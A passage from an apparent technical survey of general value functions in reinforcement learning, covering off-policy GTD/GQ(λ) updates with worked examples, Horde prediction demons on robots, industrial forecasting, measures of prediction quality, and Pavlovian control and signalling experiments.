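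In the two-state example, this is just enough to stop the divergence. The example uses state values, so the algorithm is GTD(λ), the state-value counterpart of GQ(λ), with λ at 0. With θ at 10, the errors for going right are 8 in the first state and −2 in the second. A single weight w can't match both, and it settles at 0.8. The ordinary update then averages +2 per step and the correction −2.16, before either is multiplied by the step size. The total is −0.16, so θ falls towards 0, but only by 0.16% per step at a step size of 0.1.

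### Two updates by hand

Suppose a demon predicts light for the policy "always drive forward". Its features are one-hot: each combination of state and action has its own feature, so each weight is the estimate for one combination. Let γ = 0.9, λ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and α_w = 0.05, with a terminal value of 0. All weights and traces start at 0. The robot drives forward half the time, so ρ is 2 when it does.

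The robot drives forward from a door to a desk, where the light reads 1. All estimates are 0, so the error is 1. The weight for driving forward at the door rises by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the matching entry of w rises by 0.05. The correction is 0 because w was still 0 when the demon calculated line 4.

The robot then drives forward from the desk to a window, where the light reads 4. The trace for the door is now 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.9, and the trace for the desk is 1. The error is 4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 4, so the desk's estimate rises by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and the door's by 0.1 × 4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The correction multiplies w·e, which is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, by γ(1 − λ) = 0.45 to get about 0.02. This lowers the window's estimate by about 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002.

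| Weight for driving forward | Start | After first move | After second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ, at the door | 0 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| θ, at the desk | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| θ, at the window | 0 | 0 | −0.002 |
| w, at the door | 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| w, at the desk | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The negative estimate at the window is a minor drawback of the method. The correction is unnecessary with one-hot features, because no two estimates share a weight. As learning continues, the expected errors shrink, and w and the correction shrink with them.

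If the robot had turned at the desk instead, the ratio and the door's trace would both have become 0. The demon would still have learned something about turning at the desk, because that action value is for turning once and then only driving forward. A control demon makes the same five calculations, but its π always selects the action with the highest current estimate.

The five lines are the same whether or not the cumulant is the agent's reward, and whether or not a program will act on the result. If an engineer relabelled the light sensor as the reward channel, every number in the table would stay the same. The robot's behaviour does affect learning, because it determines ρ and which states the robot visits. A program that acted on the estimates would therefore change the data the demon learns from, but not the update rule.

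### Answer functions and cost

Sutton and colleagues call the features, the behaviour policy and the trace rate "answer functions". These determine which approximation GQ(λ) eventually reaches to the correct values, which the question functions define.

Suppose the correct values in two situations are 10 and 2, but the features are the same in both, so the demon has to give both the same estimate. With λ at 1, the estimate will settle at 6 if the robot visits them equally often and at 9.2 if it spends 90% of its time in the first, even though the correct values are the same in either case. With a lower λ, the estimate may settle at a different number, because the demon then learns partly from its other estimates.

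All the demons in Horde share one set of features and one behaviour policy. This saves a lot of computation, but Günther, Ady and colleagues (2019) argue in *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta...* that no single feature set or step size will suit every prediction. Their method learns a separate step size for each feature. On data from a prosthetic arm with 108 sensor readings, it predicted about as well as ordinary TD learning with a carefully hand-tuned step size.

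The computation in a GQ(λ) update grows in proportion to the number of features. If the features are all 0 or 1, an efficient program can limit it to a small multiple of the number that are 1. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2018; first appeared in 2012) used 6,065 features, of which 457 were active at a time. Least-squares methods avoid the risk of divergence without a second weight vector, but with that many features they need a matrix of about 37 million numbers. GQ(λ) needs three vectors of 6,065 numbers for each demon, and it doesn't have to store past experience.

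### Estimating errors for a thousand policies

White and colleagues began with 795 predictions, one for each combination of 53 sensors, five simple target policies and three discount factors. A laptop updated them all in 45 milliseconds, within the robot's 100-millisecond cycle. No prediction diverged in the reported run, but some had in earlier runs with larger step sizes.

To check the predictions, the researchers regularly interrupted the robot's random behaviour and made it follow one of the target policies for five seconds. These tests took up half of the 7.3-hour run. With a thousand target policies, testing each one once would take well over an hour. For the longest predictions they wanted to make, an accurate test would have needed more than 30 seconds, so testing each policy once would have taken over eight hours.

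They therefore estimated the projected Bellman error during learning, using the second weight vector that each demon already had. The error is approximately the dot product of w and the average of δe. A version that takes even less computation keeps a running average of the single number δ(w·e). In a seven-state simulation, where they could compute the true error, both versions followed it closely, even after they replaced the learned weights with random ones. On the robot, they reset 265 predictions to zero partway through a run, and the estimates rose and fell much as the error in the tests did.

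With this measure, the robot learned 1,000 predictions about 1,000 randomly generated policies in seven hours, at 85 milliseconds per cycle on a desktop computer. The estimated errors fell, but the robot never followed these policies to check the predictions. A low projected Bellman error also doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. It can reach zero even when the features are too crude to distinguish important situations, because it excludes any error the features can't represent. The estimate also starts at zero, before w has been updated, so a new demon briefly appears to have no error. White later developed the measure further in his thesis, where he called it RUPEE and used it to track thousands of predictions.

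### Comparing the algorithms

Another way to prevent divergence is to change how much each update counts. Sutton, Mahmood and White's emphatic TD multiplies each update by a running total F. At every step, F becomes 1 + γρF, with ρ taken from the previous step, so it grows while the robot does what the target policy would do. In the two-state example, this gives the second state 19 times the weight of the first. With θ at 10, the average update, before multiplying by the step size, is −34, compared with −0.16 for the gradient method. Updates that large need a smaller step size, and F can vary widely, but the method needs only one set of weights.

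Rafiee and colleagues compared emphatic and gradient methods on robots. In their first task, a motor swung back and forth, and the algorithms predicted how soon it would reach a certain angle. The emphatic methods learned faster and ended with clearly lower errors. In the second task, a wheeled robot wandered around a pen, and the algorithms predicted how soon it would hit something if it drove forward. All the methods did about equally well, with a gradient method slightly ahead. The behaviour policy departed from the target policy 10% of the time in both tasks, but crossing the pen took longer, so departures interrupted more runs. They conclude that emphatic methods are better when behaviour is close to the target policy and gradient methods are better when it is more random. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in their sensors and features.

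In their third task, a control problem, a robot had to learn which way to turn to face its charging station as quickly as possible. Greedy-GQ, the control version of the gradient method, learned the best policy sooner than Q-learning and varied less between runs, though each was run only four times.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task*, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) tested eleven algorithms, using about 20,000 combinations of algorithm and settings, in a small simulation of a car approaching an obstacle. With full bootstrapping (λ = 0), the emphatic methods reached an error of about 0.15, and nearly all the others about 0.32. At λ = 1, the emphatic methods, the gradient methods and ordinary off-policy TD all reached about 0.1. So the emphatic methods' main advantage was that they were less sensitive to λ. Ghiassian and Sutton warn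 that another task could reverse the ranking.

### Choosing what the robot does

In all these comparisons, the researchers fixed the behaviour policy in advance. A robot could learn more from the same number of steps if it went where its predictions most needed data. White demonstrated a simple version of this with a robot that adapted its behaviour to the learning errors of several GVFs.

Jain, Hanna and Precup (2024), in *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations*, derive a rule for this, which they call GVFExplorer. It relies on the fact that an average takes more samples to estimate when the outcomes vary more. For each GVF i, the agent learns both the prediction and the variance of the return, Mᵢ(s, a). The behaviour policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to

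√( Σ πᵢ(a | s)² Mᵢ(s, a) )

where the sum runs over the GVFs. Suppose there is one GVF, its target policy picks left and right equally often, and the variance is 9 on the left and 1 on the right. The rule sends the agent left three times as often as right. With 100 samples, the variance of the estimated state value is ¼ × 9/75 + ¼ × 1/25 = 0.04, compared with 0.05 if the agent had gone each way 50 times.

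In simulated grid worlds, the average squared error with GVFExplorer was between 29% and 91% lower than with the best alternative, and the improvement was smallest with 40 GVFs at once. When the target policies already led fairly directly to the cumulants, following each policy in turn reached a similar error with fewer samples. Jain and colleagues didn't test cumulants on very different scales, where they expect the agent to spend too much time on the larger ones. Changing a sensor's units from volts to millivolts would multiply its variance by a million, so a designer would have to put the cumulants on a common scale first.

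More recent work has mostly addressed narrower problems. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) designs behaviour to reduce the variance of return estimates for one target policy while that policy is improving. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) looks for data-collection policies that still work well when the environment's transitions change. *Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (2026) evaluates many policies from shared data, but in linear bandits, where decisions have no later consequences. In that setting, the algorithm can plan which data to collect before it observes any rewards.

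GVFExplorer's variance estimates are themselves much like GVFs. They obey a Bellman equation,

M(s, a) = E[δ² + γ²ρ² M(s′, a′)]

in which the squared TD error plays the part of the cumulant and γ²ρ² replaces the discount factor. If the original GVFs predict light, the agent doesn't seek out bright places. It goes more often to places where the amount of light is hard to predict, because its behaviour policy uses M and not the light predictions. The agent learns both sets of numbers from the same steps with similar updates, and neither involves a reward for the agent. If an engineer deleted the line of code that turns M into action probabilities and had the agent act at random, it could go on learning M with the same update.

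## Robots and machines whose predictions nothing acts on

In most demonstrations of general value functions (GVFs), a separate program, usually a random or fixed one, chose the robot's actions without using the predictions. These demonstrations test whether a robot can learn accurate values that have no influence on what it does.

### Time to obstacle and time to stop

Sutton and colleagues ran Horde on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped mobile robot with three wheels and sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields, nearby obstacles and the state of its own motors. It can drive into walls for hours without damage, which is useful because it often moves at random.

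In the first experiment, a single prediction demon estimated how long the robot would take to reach an obstacle if it drove straight ahead. The cumulant was 1 on every step and the terminal value was 0. The termination function was 1 until the front proximity sensor's reading passed a threshold, and 0 afterward. The value is therefore the number of steps, each about 30 milliseconds, until the sensor passes the threshold, which stands in for reaching the obstacle.

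The robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting. The demon's only features were 26 intervals of the front sensor's range. For three of these intervals, Sutton and colleagues compared the demon's predictions with the number of steps the robot took to reach the wall, and the two matched closely.

In the second experiment, the robot alternated between spinning at full speed and resting, and a demon predicted how many steps a wheel would take to stop. The robot began on carpet. The researchers suspended it in the air after the wheel had passed through its high-speed range 338 times while stopping, and moved it to a wood floor after 534 passes. Each time, the predictions adjusted to the new stopping time. The question functions stayed the same throughout, but the correct answer changed because it also depends on the world. The demon's features described only the wheel's speed,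 so it couldn't recognise a surface and had to relearn the answer after each change.

Together, the two predictions could keep a robot safe. If it needs 40 steps to stop and will reach the wall in 30, it should already be braking. Sutton and colleagues suggest adjusting a robot's behaviour in this way, but they didn't try it. They ran the two demons in separate experiments, so no program had both predictions to compare.

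### Nexting

Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, had the same robot learn 2,160 predictions at once. "Nexting" is a psychologist's term for the way people constantly predict what is about to happen to them, such as the next note of a melody. The robot predicted each of its 53 sensor readings and 487 of its own features over about 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds, using discount factors of 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875 respectively. The robot took ten steps per second, so the longest of these periods was about 80 steps.

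A fixed program drove the robot around the walls of a two-metre pen for more than three hours, taking a random action 5% of the time. A laptop updated all the predictions in 55 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond cycle. The predictions were about the wall-following itself, so the researchers could check them against what the sensors recorded next.

A lamp stood in one corner of the pen, and one of the light sensors reached its maximum on every lap. The 8-second prediction for that sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before the robot moved away from it. Averaged over 100 laps, the prediction nearly matched the actual return. The prediction was inaccurate for a while when the robot stopped beside the lamp to let its motors cool, because until then the robot had mostly driven past without stopping.

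By the end of the run, the light prediction was about as accurate as one made with the best possible weights for those features, which the researchers calculated afterwards from the whole recording. *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, by Modayil, White and colleagues, compares it with other methods. A model that used the last 300 light readings did worse than temporal-difference learning, and a learner with a single constant feature did worst. These comparisons covered only one of the 2,160 predictions. For the rest, the main result is that every prediction had a lower error than the best constant guess. This is a weak test, though not a trivial one for a noisy signal such as acceleration.

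Modayil and colleagues write that the signal each demon predicts "does not indicate a quantity that the robot wishes to maximize". The wall-following program would have driven the same laps if all the predictions had stayed at their initial value of zero.

The same paper describes a prosthetic arm whose predictions came closer to being useful. An amputee has too few muscle signals to control every joint separately, so the user of this arm sends a switching signal to step through four joints in a fixed order. After less than 15 minutes of learning, the joint with the highest predicted movement was often the one the user selected next. The researchers calculated from a recording that offering the joints in order of predicted movement would have cut the switching time in a 21-minute session to 8.5 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the best fixed order. The arm didn't actually reorder the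 joints, and in practice users might lose some of the gain by having to check which joint comes next.

### Eight control demons without control

Nexting can't show whether a value's form is enough to direct action, because its predictions lack two of the features that seem most likely to matter. They are attached to states rather than actions, and they involve no maximum over actions. Control demons learn values with both features, and Sutton and colleagues trained eight of these demons while the Critterbot spun in place at random.

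Every tenth of a second, the robot rotated left, rotated right or stopped, with a bias towards repeating its last action. Each of the eight demons had a different sensor reading as its cumulant. Four used proximity sensors, and the others used the magnetometer, the speed of a wheel, a heat sensor and a detector for the charging station's infrared beacon. The discount factor was 0.98, so their horizon was about five seconds. Over 100,000 steps, or just under three hours, the demons learned how to maximise these readings.

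The robot couldn't have followed all eight policies at the same time. The highest values for wheel speed came from spinning continuously, while those for the proximity sensor on the robot's tail came from turning to a certain angle and staying there.

To test what the demons had learned, the researchers occasionally interrupted the random spinning and switched off learning. For the next 250 steps, the robot always took the action with the highest value according to one of the demons. They tested each demon ten times from each of three starting angles, so a full round for all eight took 60,000 steps, or 100 minutes.

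The robot spun without stopping when the wheel-speed demon controlled it. When the tail-sensor demon did, the robot quickly rotated clockwise and stopped where the sensor reading was highest. By the end of training, all eight policies were close to optimal. In separate runs, a single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps to perform similarly well. Training eight demons that way, one after another, would have taken about twice as long as training them together.

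Learning was off during the tests, so the values that made the robot spin were the same ones that had not affected its behavior a moment earlier. Only the program that chose the actions had changed. The robot had therefore learned accurate action values without acting on them. (Whether such values are still instructions in some sense is a philosophical question.) During training, each control demon's update did select the highest-valued next action to calculate the error, but that selection changed only the demon's own weights.

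The experiment doesn't separate the effect of using the predictions from the effect of the researchers' intentions, because the researchers chose the eight cumulants and planned from the start to hand over the robot. They also never had the robot take the lowest-valued action, so the experiment didn't show that the same numbers can produce opposite behaviour, although the mathematics implies that they can.

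Another of their experiments separated learning from behaviour completely. The robot wandered around a pen with a bright light on one side for 61,200 steps, or 8.5 hours, choosing at random from 27 combinations of wheel speeds. The researchers trained a control demon on the recording afterwards, with the front light sensor as its cumulant, so the demon's values couldn't have influenced the wandering. They then tested the demon by letting it choose the actions, with the robot starting at the centre of the pen, facing away from the light. The robot typically turned at once and drove to the light. Over seven pairs of runs, its light readings were much higher than under the random policy, though a random policy is easy to beat.

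These experiments include three cases that are easy to confuse:

| Case | Example | What the values estimate | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction demon | Time to obstacle | Steps left if the robot drives forward | Cycles between forward, reverse and rest |
| Idle control demon | Wheel speed, during training | Future wheel speed if the robot maximises it from the next step on | Spins at random |
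| Control demon in charge | Wheel speed, during a test | The same | Takes the action with the highest value |

Most of this evidence comes from one laboratory, at the University of Alberta. *Unleashing the Horde* (Planting, 2012), a bachelor's thesis from elsewhere, rebuilt the architecture in a simple simulation and got mixed results. One demon predicted that the agent would finish in 30.7 steps, but the agent took 39.0 on average. Another demon predicted the chance of entering a certain area. When Planting made that area cover the whole world, the correct prediction was 1, but the demon predicted 0.906. Planting couldn't explain either error. In the second case, every possible move immediately gave the demon the correct answer, so the cause was more likely a problem with the training or code than a difficult prediction.

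### A water plant and jet engines

Researchers have applied GVFs to industrial machinery as well as robots, and there a forecast can be useful even if it controls nothing. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *GVFs in the Real World*, used data from a working drinking-water plant with 480 sensors, each read once per second. The plant adds chemicals to river water to make the dissolved solids clump together, then draws the water through a filter. Several times a day, it runs the process backwards to clean the filter.

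The researchers trained neural networks to predict individual sensor readings with a discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of about 100 seconds. After four days of training data, the filter-pressure network's predictions closely matched the actual returns on the fifth day. The network predicted the rise in pressure during an early-morning maintenance clean but got its shape wrong.

Janjua and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to make a more conventional forecast, the sensor reading exactly 100 seconds ahead. The GVF predictions had lower errors on all five sensors compared, relative to how much each target varied. Janjua and colleagues acknowledge that these errors aren't directly comparable, because the two networks predict different things. The GVF target is a weighted sum of many future readings, which smooths out brief spikes and probably makes it easier to predict. An operator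 who needs to know the pressure at a particular moment can't use that sum instead.

The GVF has a practical advantage in learning because temporal-difference learning can update a prediction one second later, when the next reading arrives, while the conventional method has to wait the full 100 seconds.

In a longer test, the researchers trained and tuned the networks on data from November and evaluated them on the first week of December. The predictions of filter pressure and water temperature started far from the correct values. A network that kept learning soon corrected these errors, but a frozen copy did not. A frozen network had been good enough in the one-day test.

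Janjua and colleagues ran these tests on recorded data, which they fed to the networks one reading at a time. They describe this as equivalent to making predictions at the live plant, which is true only because nothing at the plant depended on the predictions. If an operator had changed the chemical dose in response to a forecast, the recording would no longer show what happened next. Predictions that nothing acts on are therefore much easier to test, and the best evidence for the accuracy of GVFs comes from them. That evidence doesn't show that the predictions would stay accurate once a controller used them. Janjua and colleagues leave control to future work and suggest, among other things, triggering simple rules when a prediction reaches a certain level.

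*General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) defines GVFs without actions. Its GVFs predict how long a machine will keep working and how it will fail, which requires only a process that moves from state to state until it reaches a failure. For remaining life, the cumulant is 1 on every step that the machine is still working. For each type of failure, the cumulant is 1 if the machine fails in that way on the next step and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the remaining-life GVF is the expected remaining life, and each failure GVF is the probability of that type of failure.

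Suppose a model estimates that an engine has 50 flights left, and after one more flight it estimates 45. The temporal-difference target for the earlier estimate is 1 + 45 = 46, so the model can lower that estimate before the engine fails. A conventional model learns from the true number of flights left, which is unknown until then. The GVF method can therefore learn from short fragments of a maintenance record, even if nobody knows which engine they came from.

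With complete records, this reduced the error only modestly. In a simulation with 600 test machines, the average error in predicted remaining life was 6.2% of a machine's monitored lifetime, compared with 7.2% for the same network trained conventionally. The difference was much larger with anonymous fragments. On the hardest of four sets of simulated jet engine data from NASA, with half of the fragments available, the error was 21%, compared with 61% for conventional training.

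The conventional network could learn only from fragments that included a failure, so it had far less training data. That limitation is realistic, but the researchers didn't compare their method with survival models, which can use records that end before a failure. For the engine data, they also chose every method's settings by error on the test engines, and they warn that the results may be optimistic.

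These GVFs are state values, so a greedy program would also need a model to choose between options. A maintenance crew could still use them, for instance by replacing any engine predicted to have fewer than 20 flights left. But the crew would then remove engines before they failed, so future records would contain fewer of the failures the GVFs have to predict. Yan and colleagues note that their method needs fragments that represent how machines normally change, and leave maintenance decisions to future work.

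### When a low error picks a useless prediction

Only people used the predictions in these experiments. Engineers chose the cumulants, plotted the predictions against the returns and decided what to work on next. The experiments therefore show that a robot can have accurate values that don't affect its behaviour, but they don't show that such values would be useful without an engineer to interpret them.

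A robot with thousands of predictions would need a way to decide which to keep. Thielstrom and Meeden, in *Exploration and Machine Learning with the Horde Architecture*, point out that Horde doesn't provide a way to apply what it has learned to a task. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) raises the related problem of how to evaluate a prediction as knowledge. The obvious approach is to keep the most accurate ones.

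Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, argue that choosing predictions by their error can select the wrong ones. They start with a thought experiment in which a signal switches on and off. One estimator rises before the signal does, and the other only repeats what the signal has just done. The second can have the lower error even though it predicts nothing.

In a simplified version, a touch sensor reads 1 for the 20 steps that a robot is against a wall and 0 before and after, and the task is to predict the next reading. An estimator that copies the current reading is wrong by 1 when the contact begins and again when it ends, so its squared errors add up to 2. A second estimator rises one step before the contact begins and falls one step before it ends, but it rises only to 0.5, so its squared errors add up to 20 × 0.25 = 5. The first estimator has the lower error,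 although only the second gives any warning of the wall.

If the second estimator rose to 1 instead of 0.5, its error would be 0. More generally, no estimator can have a lower expected squared error than the correct values. The problem arises when one has to choose between imperfect estimates, as is nearly always the case on a real robot.

Kearney and colleagues then tested this in the video game Minecraft. An agent moved around a square room, and its only inputs were the image in front of it and a signal for whether it was touching something. The first GVF predicted whether the agent would touch something if it reached out. Two more GVFs, touch-left and touch-right, predicted what the touch prediction would be if the agent turned left or right. Their cumulant was the touch prediction, so they depended on its quality.

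The researchers trained two versions of this system for 250,000 steps and repeated the experiment 30 times. In one version, the touch prediction used tile-coded features. In the other, it had a single feature that was always 1, so it couldn't distinguish a wall straight ahead from an empty room. The prediction could only rise after the agent touched something and then fall again.

They compared the two using RUPEE, White's running estimate of the projected Bellman error. The useless touch prediction had the lower error. It made the other two predictions badly wrong, but their RUPEE scores were only slightly worse than in the good version. When the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, the touch-left prediction indicated a wall on the left even as the agent turned away from it.

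This result is less surprising because RUPEE ignores errors that the features can't represent, and a single constant feature can represent almost nothing, so a low score was nearly guaranteed. The room was simple enough for the researchers to work out the correct answers, and the tile-coded prediction was clearly closer to them. The Minecraft experiment is therefore evidence against RUPEE as a substitute for accuracy, more than against accuracy itself. That is still a serious problem for Horde because, as Modayil and colleagues point out, a robot can test predictions about only one way of behaving at a time, so engineers often have to rely on a substitute.

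Kearney and colleagues propose looking at how the demon learns. Like Günther and colleagues, they give each feature its own step size, which grows if successive updates keep pushing the feature's weight in the same direction and shrinks if they overshoot. If the features suit the prediction, the weights should settle and the step sizes should become small.

This worked for touch-left and touch-right. The step sizes shrank in the good version but stayed at about 0.25 in the bad one. It didn't work for the touch prediction itself, because late in training the step sizes were similar in both versions. The single constant feature had settled too, without contributing much. The researchers therefore combined the step size α with the size of the weight w:

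relevance = |w| / α

A feature scores highly if its weight is large and has stopped changing. With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.9 scores 90 and a weight of 0.05 scores 5. This measure separated the good and bad versions of all three predictions.

Using the weights to evaluate a prediction is promising, but the evidence comes from one simple room and from a comparison where the researchers already knew which version was better. The weights also depend on the units of the cumulant. Recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres would make them 100 times larger, so the measure seems suitable only for comparing predictions of the same signal. It also measures only whether the features are relevant to the prediction, so a well-learned prediction of motor heat would score highly even on a robot whose motors never get hot enough to matter.

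Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, object on more philosophical grounds to treating a prediction as knowledge by itself. They use Charles Peirce's theory of signs, in which smoke means campers are nearby only once somebody interprets it that way, by applying a general concept to a particular case. A GVF relates sensations to one another, but it averages over all of a robot's experience, so the robot can't use it to recognise that the wall it has just hit is the one it hit 100 steps ago. Kearney and Oxton conclude that predictions have no meaning independent of other processes. However, they think general concepts are missing, not action. They suggest building a model that connects many predictions, and a robot could have such a model without ever acting on it.

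The most direct way to test whether a prediction is useful is to give it to a system and see whether the system performs better. In the Minecraft experiment, the prediction was used only to make other predictions. Planting tested a prediction that affected behaviour, in a task where the colour of a nearby spot indicated which of two destinations was good. A control demon reached the good destination in 35 of 100 runs without a prediction of the colour, and in all 100 with that prediction added to its features. The demon had no other information about the colour, so the comparison shows the value of having that information. A simple memory of the colour would presumably have worked just as well.

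## Experiments that tie a prediction to a fixed response

The simplest way to make a prediction affect behaviour is to tie it to a fixed response. For example, a shutter can drop over a robot's camera whenever the predicted light level goes above 5. Learning changes the prediction but not the response to it. Researchers call this Pavlovian control, after Ivan Pavlov's experiments on dogs.

### Classical conditioning

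A dog salivates when it has food in its mouth. If a bell rings shortly before each meal, the dog starts to salivate at the bell. Psychologists call this classical conditioning. The food is the unconditioned stimulus, because the dog responds to it without any training, and the bell is the conditioned stimulus.

In Pavlovian conditioning, food follows the cue whether or not the dog salivates, so the food isn't a reward for salivating, though a hungry dog no doubt likes it. In instrumental conditioning, a rat might get food only if it presses a lever. Dayan and Berridge (2014) write that learning is Pavlovian when the cue produces the response directly, regardless of what the response achieves.

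In *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) argue that learning a prediction can change behaviour even if no reward selects the response, because the prediction changes the timing of a response the animal already has. A dog already salivates at food, but saliva takes a moment to flow. A dog that starts salivating when a bell rings before the food can swallow sooner than one that waits for the food. Similarly, a rabbit that regularly hears a tone before a puff of air learns to blink before the puff arrives.

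### A threshold and two actions

The computational version needs only one rule, which selects action a₁ if the prediction is above a threshold τ and a₂ otherwise. Pilarski and colleagues trace it to *Prediction Driven Behavior*, a 2014 workshop paper by Modayil and Sutton. The system learns the prediction from experience, usually as a GVF whose cumulant is the event of interest. A designer chooses the threshold and both actions.

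The right threshold depends on how far ahead the prediction extends, how accurate it is, and how long the response takes to work. Suppose a robot's bumper reads 1 when it hits a wall and 0 otherwise. The sum stops at the hit, and γ is 0.9 until then. If the robot will hit the wall on its nth step from now, the correct prediction is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. That is 0.73 four steps away and 0.66 five steps away, so with a threshold of 0.7 the robot starts braking four steps before the wall. If γ were 0.5, the prediction four steps away would be only 0.125, and the robot wouldn't brake until the last step. Lowering the threshold would fix that, but with a noisy prediction it would also cause more false alarms.

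The predictions in these experiments are state values with no maximum over actions, and the cumulant is not the agent's reward. They still determine what the robot does, because a program acts on them.

Pilarski and colleagues mention more elaborate rules, which could let the prediction set the strength of the response as well as its timing, or combine several predictions, as when an animal salivates for meat but not while it is running.

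### Stimulating a cat's hind limb

Dalrymple, Roszko and colleagues, in *Pavlovian Control of Intraspinal Microstimulation to Produce Over-Ground Walking*, used this rule to control walking. They wanted a device for people whose spinal cord injury has left one leg working. The device has to move the weak leg in time with the good one.

The experiment used eight anaesthetised cats, each supported in a sling over a walkway. A person moved one hind limb by hand through the motions of walking, to stand in for a healthy leg. Electrodes in the spinal cord used small currents to activate the muscles of the other hind limb. Sensors measured the force under the hand-moved limb and how fast that limb was rotating. The controller had to determine when to switch the stimulated limb to the next phase of its step.

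The researchers compared two controllers. The reaction-based one switched when a sensor reading crossed a threshold. The Pavlovian one learned to predict the readings and switched when a prediction crossed a threshold.

Both controllers produced alternating steps. Four people took turns moving the limb, and the researchers had to retune the reaction-based thresholds by hand for each person, whereas the Pavlovian controller needed no retuning. Its predictions began triggering the switches within four steps, and it coped with a change of person or cat and recovered from mistakes during walking. According to Dalrymple's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning to Characterize Motor Patterns and Restore Walking after Neural Injury*, which includes this work, the controller started some trials with no knowledge and built on earlier learning in others.

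The thesis also describes a treadmill experiment in which the stimulated limb stopped bearing weight properly at faster speeds when the controller only reacted to its sensors. Dalrymple then had the controller predict the duration of each step and, when it predicted a fast one, use that prediction to time the step's phases. Three of the four prediction methods improved weight-bearing. These were conventional supervised predictions, not GVFs, but the results show why a controller might need to act before its sensor readings change.

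The cats walked with either controller, so the main advantage of Pavlovian control on the walkway was that it needed less tuning. The cats had intact spinal cords and made no voluntary movements, and the person moving the other leg could have slowed down to let the stimulated leg catch up. A leg that a patient moves might be harder to predict.

The predictions were about the limb moved by hand, but the response moved the other limb. A prediction that the left paw is about to take the cat's weight doesn't determine what the right paw should do. The researchers supplied the connection between prediction and response, because they knew that the two limbs should be in opposite phases.

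### Frost Hollow

In the cat study, one controller both made the prediction and carried out the response. Pilarski and colleagues separated these jobs in a game called Frost Hollow. *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues, 2022) describes the same experiments more briefly.

The simulated version has seven locations in a row. A player standing in the middle collects half a unit of heat per step, and six units earn one point. A cold wind sometimes blows, and a player anywhere but the two ends loses all the heat collected since the last point. The middle is three moves from either end, so a player who waits for the wind before leaving can't reach an end in time.

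Two learning systems, a co-agent and an agent, play together. The co-agent has an internal clock and observes only whether the wind is blowing. It learns to predict the wind and sends a single bit to the agent, which chooses the moves. The agent observes its location, its heat, whether the wind is blowing, and the bit. It is an ordinary reinforcement learner with a table of action values, and its reward is the points. The researchers call this arrangement Pavlovian signalling because a fixed rule turns the prediction into a signal instead of a movement.

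They tried two GVFs for the co-agent, both about what actually happens, like the nexting predictions that Modayil and colleagues had a robot learn:

- In the accumulation version, the cumulant is 1 while the wind blows and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. The co-agent sends a 1 if the prediction is above 2.05.
- In the countdown version, the cumulant is 1 on every step and the sum stops when the wind arrives, so the prediction is the number of steps left. The co-agent sends a 1 if the prediction is 3.0 or less.

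On the simplest schedule, the wind blows for two steps out of every ten. The correct predictions and the resulting bits are then as follows:

| Steps until the wind | Accumulation | Bit | Countdown | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.40 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.91 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both predictions are correct and about the same wind, but a high number is the warning in one case and a low number in the other. If an engineer swapped the predictions but left the two comparisons in place, the co-agent receiving the accumulation values would send a constant alarm, because those values would never exceed 3.0. The other co-agent would send a 1 while the wind was three or more steps away and a 0 for the last two steps.

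The bit has a fixed meaning for the co-agent. Pilarski and colleagues say that the cumulant, discount, policy and threshold determine this meaning. In the countdown version, a 1 means that the co-agent predicts the wind within three steps. For the agent, the bit is at first just another input, no more connected to danger than the agent's location is. The agent has to learn by trial and error what to do when the bit is 1.

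### What the agent learned to do with the bit

The co-agent learned much faster than the agent. On the regular schedule, its predictions settled within about 500 steps, or 50 gusts of wind. The accumulation version sent consistent bits after about 200 steps. The countdown version's predictions all started at zero, below its threshold, so it sent only warnings for about the first 100 steps.

The agent needed around 600 episodes of 1,000 steps each to approach its best performance, which is over a thousand times as long. Its task was also harder, because it had to collect heat for twelve steps and protect that heat from the wind before it received any reward.

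Without a co-agent, the agent earned nothing. The highest possible score on the regular schedule was 50 points per episode. For comparison, the researchers built an oracle, a co-agent that knew exactly when the wind would come and sent a 1 whenever the wind was at most three steps away. Agents with the oracle often scored best, but agents with the best learning co-agents came close to or matched them.

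Pilarski and colleagues also wrote an agent by hand that went to shelter when the bit was 1 and to the middle when it was 0. They note that this policy isn't optimal in some versions of the game. On the regular schedule, for example, an agent that obeys every three-step warning spends four of every ten steps in the middle. It collects two units of heat per gust, so it needs three gusts for a point and earns about 33 points per episode. To reach 50, an agent has to shelter from one gust and ignore the warning for the next, so that it completes its six units just before the wind arrives and has no heat left to lose. A learning agent can discover this because it also observes how much heat it has.

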